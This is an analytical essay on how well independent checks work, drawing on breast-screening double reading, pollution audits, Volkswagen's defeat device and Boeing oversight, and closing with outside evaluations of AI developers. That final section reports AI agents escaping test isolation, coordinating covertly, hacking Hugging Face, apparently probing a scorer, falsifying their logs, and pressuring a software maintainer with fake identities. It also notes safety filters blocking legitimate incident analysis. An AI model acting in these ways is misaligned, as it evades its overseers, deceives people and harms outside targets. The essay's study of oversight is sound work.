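| Share of recalls that were cancer | 21% | 13% |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but raised between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer. The first reader raised fewer than four per cancer. The extra cancers were also milder on average, and some might never have harmed the women who had them. Among the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found.

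These figures also give a rough idea of how far the two readers' misses overlap. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed another 162 cancers in women the programme had not recalled, and a separate review of the technicians' opinions had already found six more. The first reader therefore missed 250 of 866 known cancers, or 29%. The second reader caught 82 of those 250 and missed the other 168, or 67%. If the second readers were about as accurate as the first and their misses were independent, they would have missed about 29% of the 250.

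The real overlap is probably smaller than that, because some of the 162 cancers had not yet formed or did not show on the images. Even so, the pattern resembles the one among Knight and Leveson's students, who worked separately but still failed on the same difficult inputs. Coolen and colleagues also could not tell whether the first readers would have been more careful without a second reader, which was one of Sagan's worries about redundancy.

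### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. The evidence for this practice is much weaker than the evidence for double reading. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. With a difference that small, nurses would have to perform nearly 1,200 second checks to prevent one error, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

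A later systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that most of the comparative studies in the review did not define independent checking or investigate how consistently nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective. The review's evidence does not support that stronger conclusion, because a study cannot show that independent checks fail without establishing whether the nurses checked independently.

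They probably often do not. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, describes routine checks that range from separate verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already has the answer in mind. Interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of free colleagues interfere with these checks. In a hospital simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant performed one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item.

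A second signature on a medicine chart is therefore weak evidence that a second observer examined the medicine. In the Dutch screening programme, each reader had to record a verdict on every examination, and researchers could later compare those verdicts with the women's diagnoses, so the screening studies are a much better test of how much a second look helps.

### When the second reader knows the first verdict

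To see how much a second check loses when the first verdict is visible, suppose the second observer simply adopts the first one's approval in a share $c$ of cases and judges the rest properly. Let $m$ be the second observer's miss rate, when judging properly, on errors that the first one missed. The share of the first observer's misses that the second one catches is then

$$(1-c)(1-m)$$

In the Dutch data, $m$ was about 67%, so a second reader who never copied caught about 33% of the first reader's misses. One who copied half the approvals would catch about 16%, and one who copied all of them would catch none, however skilled. Copying also makes agreement less informative, because a separate second approval adds some evidence that the images are clear and a copied one adds none.

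Actual readers copy much less than this, and they do not copy every kind of verdict. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. The computer system hid the first reader's opinion from the second at some centres but not at others. For women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed with a recall 69.8% of the time when the verdict was hidden and 74.7% when it was visible. When the first reader had decided against a recall, the second reader recalled 2.3% of women in both conditions.

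English second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but no all-clears. This may be because first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns very little from one more all-clear, whereas a recall draws attention to a possible problem.

In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, but copying still does harm. If the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, there is usually no disagreement to settle and the woman goes for tests. When second readers could not see the first reader's verdict, the programme recalled slightly fewer women, and 22.1% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% when verdicts were visible. Part of this difference must have a cause other than copying, because first readers, who had nobody to copy, also recalled fewer women when their verdicts were hidden. Some centres may have had more experienced staff.

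The effect on missed cancers is less clear. Cooper and colleagues estimate that screening caught about 82% of cancers whether verdicts were hidden or visible. They also describe an earlier Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which screening caught 83% of cancers when verdicts were hidden and 76% when they were visible. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader's independent decision to recall always stood, whereas in England an arbiter could overrule it.

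Hiding the first verdict takes almost no extra effort, and neither study found that it led to more missed cancers. It did lead to more false alarms in the Dutch comparison, so a programme without arbitration has to decide whether the extra cancers detected justify them. When an AI reviewer and a person examine the same patch, the person can likewise record a view before opening the AI's review.

### An AI reader in Swedish breast screening

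A second radiologist has much the same training as the first. An AI system learns to read mammograms in a different way, so it may miss different cancers, and there is some evidence that it does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested a commercial system on cancers from Norway's screening programme. The system scores each examination from 1 to 10, and its older version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found and 45% of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

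The system gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that the programme's readers caught and 45% of those that surfaced later, so its misses clearly overlap with theirs. But developers typically calibrate such a system to give its top score to about a tenth of examinations, so 45% is far more than chance would produce. The scores were calculated retrospectively, and a high score does not establish that the system located the tumour or that a radiologist would have acted on it.

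The Swedish MASAI trial tested what happens when radiologists use such a system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

Hernström and colleagues explain that the AI system first scored each examination to determine how many radiologists would read it, rather than simply replacing the second reader. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the system's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading. They had instructions to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

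| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the group with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. In the Dutch programme, reading every examination twice found 82 extra cancers but produced 530 extra false alarms. The two programmes differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that concentrating second readings on the riskiest tenth of examinations uses radiologists' time better than reading everything twice.

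Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and the result established this. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1.

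Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a significant difference that lowered the miss rate from 26.2% to 19.5%. These rates need careful interpretation because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 without AI). If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the statistical range, there would have been only about 33 fewer.

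Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, not at all. Earlier detection may still have been valuable, because most of the additional invasive tumours were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. The results do not include deaths from breast cancer, so they do not show how much the women benefited.

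The trial also cannot isolate the benefit of having a different kind of reader. AI support changed which examinations got a second reading, gave radiologists a risk score, marked suspicious areas and came with an instruction to recall the riskiest cases. Any of these could have produced the gain. The radiologists also did not judge independently of the AI system, since they knew its score before they began.

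In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and the AI system acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the conventional arrangement. It keeps the three verdicts independent but doesn't reduce the number of readings by radiologists, which MASAI cut by nearly half.

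### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A radiologist who misses a cancer has either not noticed it or misjudged it. An auditor, however, may know about a problem and leave it out of the report because the client would object. Having a new reviewer or a better-trained model look again does not fix this kind of omission.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures pollution at the plant three times a year and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors must be recertified every two years, can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports, but the plant still chooses and pays its auditor.

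Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 on the old one. The new system made four changes:

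- The researchers, not the plant, picked the auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

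The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants on the old system. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, including 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it, but the repeat measurements found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

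Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm, using the same instruments and procedures, reported higher pollution at plants on the new system than at plants on the old one. The auditors had therefore not become more able. Under the old system they had a high miss rate but no blind spot, and replacing one firm with another on the same contract would have changed little.

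About six months after the last audits, plants on the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The regulator's habits explain this pattern. It imposed its harshest penalties, a closure notice or a power cutoff, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly too high. Accurate reports therefore threatened only the worst polluters. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were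 also high.

### Which reform deserves the credit

The Gujarat experiment supports the whole package of reforms, but it cannot establish how much each one contributed, because every plant on the new system got the first three together. It is sometimes cited as proof that clients should not choose and pay their auditors, but it did not test that change separately.

The accuracy bonus has the best evidence of its own, because it began a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at plants on the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year. But the timing was not random, so something else could have changed at the same time.

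The evidence for the repeat measurements is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants on the old system, where they had not expected checks. There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment.

Duflo and colleagues explain why each part might do little alone. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can compete for business by being lenient. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can pocket a higher fee, or take a bribe, and report whatever the plant wants. Higher income alone did not make auditors honest: audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money throughout, but reported more truthfully under only one of them.

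A reformer who changed only who hires the auditor would therefore be relying on theory rather than on this experiment. The repeat measurements also let the regulator test the auditor and learn its miss rate. Without them, neither the bonus nor the experiment's main result would have been possible.

The evidence covers one heavily industrial state over two years, with a regulator that had a record of punishing violations. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might fade if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but describe these numbers as far from definitive.

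### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

Even honest auditors can take readings that don't reflect a plant's usual pollution. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day, but the repeat visits were unannounced. Some of the gap between the two sets of readings may therefore have come from plants running their controls better for the audit, although this would not easily explain why so many reported readings fell just below the limit.

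Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. To certify a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that its exhaust meets legal limits in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The car used its full emission controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

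The discovery came from outside the certification system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to know how much diesel cars polluted in ordinary driving, and expected American models to do well. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on roads in California and beyond. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while the third car, a BMW, was generally at or below it.

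The engineers had also tested the two Volkswagens in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, and both cars passed. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and it had no commercial tie to Volkswagen, so it had the organisational independence that the auditors in Gujarat lacked. The cars still passed because the software responded to the test regardless of who ran it. Any number of independent laboratories could have repeated the test and got the same result. The road test succeeded because it used evidence that the software did not control.

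Of these cases, the Volkswagen one most clearly shows the value of different evidence, because the same researchers tested the same cars, which passed one test and failed the other. The researchers' independence also mattered, because it left them free to choose an unusual test and publish the result. But they could not establish why the emissions were so high or make Volkswagen explain.

The regulators had that power, and it still took them more than a year to get an answer. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and, in December 2014, began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars and found their emissions still too high. It and the EPA then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its cars contained software designed to defeat the tests. An outside observer had first reported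 the high emissions, but only regulators who could block the sale of new cars were able to get Volkswagen to explain them.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep an aircraft out of service and has no stake in Boeing's profits, so on paper it was an independent observer of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

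In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it had no second reading that could have exposed the error.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the required findings on its behalf. Boeing selected, managed and paid about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. Under an earlier system, the FAA had appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly.

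Several official investigations examined how this worked on the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of its approvals to Boeing. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

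In September 2020, a US House of Representatives committee described a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of the result but had not told the agency.

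As in Gujarat, the observers had information that the regulator needed but worked for the party that stood to lose from its disclosure. The case for a causal link is weaker here because nobody randomly assigned aircraft to FAA engineers or Boeing employees, and many safe aircraft have gone through a similar process. The technical review concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. A separate committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation also supported delegation in January 2020. Manufacturers' engineers often know a design better than anyone at the regulator, so removing them could make an inspection more independent but less competent.

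Replacing the Boeing employees with FAA staff would not have solved the whole problem either. The FAA's own specialists decided what training pilots would need, but they relied on Boeing for information. During development, Boeing had expanded MCAS so that it could operate at low speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, instead of 0.6. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the specialists about the change. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Because the specialists did not know how MCAS now worked, they left it out of their training report, and it was also left out of the manuals that airlines used.

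The FAA paid these specialists, but all their evidence about MCAS came from Boeing. The Californian laboratory had been in much the same position with Volkswagen. Paying inspectors independently removes a reason for them to stay silent, but it does not give them new evidence.

The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. In one dispute, the experts wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. They were independent and had evidence, but the managers decided not to follow their advice.

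In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The law also lets these employees speak directly to FAA staff and forbids their managers to interfere with their work, though Boeing still employs and pays them.

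## Outside evaluators of AI developers

When the FAA's specialists assessed the 737 MAX, everything they knew about MCAS came from Boeing. Outside evaluators of AI models similarly depend on developers, who control the models and logs and employ the staff who understand them. Developers have nevertheless given competitors, a research non-profit and a government institute access to their systems. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two tests, and the records of both show who noticed and how.

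### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They tested for harmful tendencies, such as helping users commit crimes or encouraging their delusions. Each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's evaluation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. OpenAI (2025) evaluated Anthropic's models in return and found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions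 in tests for invented facts. This prevented some false statements, but the models were still often wrong when they did answer.

It is unclear whether either company learned of a fault that its own checks had missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its internal tests had already given similar results for reasoning models. Anthropic's researchers said they had learned about limitations in Claude, but did not say which ones were new to them. If each company had first given a third party a sealed list of the faults it knew about, the two could have counted the new ones. The exercise mainly shows that the two developers' tests tend to agree, which could be because both overlook the same faults.

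Developers build tests around their own models. Anthropic designed some of its scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations people had devised to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on it. A developer may have no test for a fault its own models never show, so it would miss that fault in a competitor's model.

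In Anthropic's main test, a Claude agent invented situations and played the user in thousands of conversations. A Claude judge then scored them, usually without being told the model's name. Hiding the name does not remove the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found. Any such bias was too weak to put Claude ahead of o3 overall, but it could have affected smaller differences.

Each company also had trouble testing unfamiliar models fairly. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of conversations. Claude models were much better at secretly completing a harmful task alongside an innocent one, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the software. At OpenAI, errors by an automatic grader made Claude look worse than o3 in one test of resistance to manipulation.

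Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of safety testing because they take so much organising. They suggest that releasing test materials publicly may be easier to scale. More developers would then run each test, but those relying on the public collection would all share its gaps.

### The victim notices first

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. They overcame both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a chronology of the incident in a technical report.

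| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal service; they shut it down and make fixes |
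| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | After another alarm, OpenAI investigates and finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

People at OpenAI had therefore noticed agents misbehaving on at least three occasions before the break-in. The main failure was in how the company responded to these warnings. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. A better monitor, or one from another company, would have produced one more warning for a process that was already failing to act on warnings.

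Hugging Face noticed the attack because it could see what was happening on its own servers, but it could not see who was responsible. OpenAI had records of its agents but had not connected them with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies identified the attacker by comparing their records.

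As the victim, Hugging Face also had a strong reason to investigate and could cut off the agents' access itself. But a victim can detect an attack only after it has started, and some would not detect it at all. The discovery is good evidence that a separate record is valuable, but developers can't use the people their agents might harm as a substitute for monitoring.

Hugging Face also encountered a common cause of failure among the AI models it asked for help. The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack with help from an open-weight Chinese model. Switching to another heavily filtered model might not have helped, because such filters can mistake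 the analysis of an attack for an attempt to carry one out.

OpenAI argues that it already had a suitable observer, the automatic review system from its commercial products. The system was not running during the tests, but when OpenAI ran it on a set of the agents' records after the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. If OpenAI is right, an internal checker could have raised the alarm without any outsider. However, OpenAI did not publish a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for this exercise, and someone would still have had to act on an alarm during the tests.

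### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then brought in METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

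About 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would not deter an agent that wanted to fool the scorer.

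This is the clearest case of an outside evaluator's interpretation differing from the developer's. It does not establish that OpenAI would have overlooked the point on its own, since OpenAI's staff were still investigating and its report drew partly on METR's work.

METR got better evidence during the investigation because it objected to what OpenAI first provided. On the first visit, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted the gaps, and OpenAI eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule that covered agents that had used the message board. METR revised its report substantially as a result. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR would have based its conclusions on a much narrower sample chosen by the company under examination.

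METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were small experiments and easy to recognise. METR saw no sign of more ambitious tampering but could not rule it out. An investigator who depends on an agent's own records needs some way to confirm them, such as a log the agent cannot access.

The largest weakness was that the investigators had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, slightly more than the three investigators had in total over six eight-hour days. METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

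METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysing agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

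A second check by the same model therefore produced a less accurate result. METR's staff caught this error but expect that they missed others, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. METR was organisationally separate from OpenAI in important ways, but its main tool shared a likely source of error with the agents METR was examining. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have shown how much the findings depended on the choice of model.

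The investigation also lacked some of what METR thinks such an inquiry should have. Readers can compare what OpenAI provided with METR's proposal for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents, which The Decoder describes.

| Access METR proposes | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
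| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |

METR's agreed scope covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The account of the early alarms therefore comes from OpenAI alone, even though the response to those alarms may have been the most important failure.

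### An outside evaluator's own incident

UK AISI also tests models for hacking ability, and its tests went wrong in the same month. Developers give it models under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

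Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

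A 24-year-old student with no part in the test was probably the first person to recognise that attack. SC Media (2026) reports that, while the agent was still active, the student warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and that the agent then tried to discredit the warning. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, UK AISI's own general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

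The student needed no special access to the model because the proposed code was public. UK AISI had far more access but was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. It has since said it will introduce real-time monitoring and tighten its controls on internet access.

UK AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way. The tests revealed important behavior in the models, but they did not show that the developers' safeguards had missed it, because UK AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It is also unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real.

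Mythos 5 was responsible for unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore not independent, and 21% may be a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would lead to unsanctioned actions.

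UK AISI and OpenAI both turned off filters for their tests, which UK AISI describes as common practice in such evaluations. In both tests, some agents had tasks that they could not complete by permitted means, or believed they could not. ExploitGym's designers estimate that about 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. In UK AISI's test, errors in the instructions led some agents to wrongly believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. METR and UK AISI both think that such tasks encourage agents to look for forbidden routes, although some agents in UK AISI's test misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

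A government institute can be independent of a developer and still test models in much the same way, because both follow common practices in the field. An outside test with an unusual design may reveal more than a standard test repeated by another organisation, as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did.

### One evaluator for much of the industry

Developers and governments also use the same evaluators. After its incident, UK AISI said it intended to ask METR for an independent review. METR lists past work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, a partnership with UK AISI, and technical assistance to the European Union's AI Office.

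An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them and apply what it learns at one to the others. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

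METR published this conclusion in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It was a useful general warning, but the assessment had ended in mid-March, before OpenAI's agents built their first message board. OpenAI was also training new models during that time. An evaluator that visits once or twice a year will often judge systems the developer has already replaced.

Reliance on one evaluator also means that a flaw in its methods can affect everyone who uses its work. If METR's AI analysts tend to describe other agents too charitably, the same error could appear in a developer's investigation, a government institute's review and advice to a regulator, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. A second team could reduce this risk by analysing a random sample of the same transcripts with a different model, much as engineers repeated a random share of the auditors'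 measurements in Gujarat.

### Who sets the terms

The four arrangements differ in the access they provided and in who controlled the results.

| Arrangement | Access | Who chose the evaluator | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–OpenAI exchange | Public models with some filters relaxed | The two companies, by agreement | Each company used its own staff | Both published, after exchanging results |
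| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information | METR, with companies that agreed to take part | No fee, but free access and model use | Public report, plus a private one for each company |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | OpenAI, by agreement | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model use | Public report, which OpenAI could redact |
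| UK AISI's testing | Models with hacking filters switched off | Developers that agreed to provide models | Public funding | UK AISI published its own incident report |

METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), describes the negotiated agreements and company-specific private reports behind the Frontier Risk Report. All four arrangements depended on a developer's consent. A company with more to hide could have refused, offered less access or agreed only to narrower questions. Outside evaluations on these terms may therefore make the industry look better than it is, even if every evaluator reports honestly.

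METR declines fees for this work, which removes one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat, but it still needs companies to give it access in the future. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say in the report that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would remove much of this pressure.

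OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledging it, and METR wrote that OpenAI had not. Readers can see where some of the gaps are and that METR accepted them, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what is important.

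### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. Their staff know the systems far better, and outsiders make mistakes that an insider would avoid. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" on the message board was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Anthropic had problems with OpenAI's tool formats for a similar reason. METR also relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had compiled the records.

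Insiders can also act faster, so outside investigators can't replace staff who have the authority to turn a system off. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped the tests and began shutting down the agents' access within hours of understanding the problem. METR's team arrived nine days later.

Security is a more difficult objection, because access can cause harm. OpenAI had encrypted the model mainly responsible for the attack and says that its own researchers could no longer use it. To let METR run it, OpenAI would have had to reactivate a model that had just helped to break into another company. Detailed reports can give attackers useful information, and copies of internal models or transcripts could leak. UK AISI's incident also shows that a capable outside organisation can lose control of a test after a developer gives it a model with fewer safeguards.

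Working on the developer's premises addresses part of this objection. METR's team read unredacted reasoning there, and OpenAI decided what could be published. Working on site protects secrets better than sending the material elsewhere, but it gives the developer more control over the evaluator's tools and time. It might also prevent an evaluator from analyzing the material with a competitor's model. OpenAI, for example, temporarily asked UK AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

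The security argument is weaker for some of the questions that OpenAI excluded. To find out why staff let the test continue on 27 June, an investigator would mainly need the alarm records, the messages that followed and interviews with the people on duty. They would not need to run a dangerous model, and could leave technical details out of the published findings. OpenAI says it is reviewing its process for responding to such incidents, so for now it is examining its own missed warnings.
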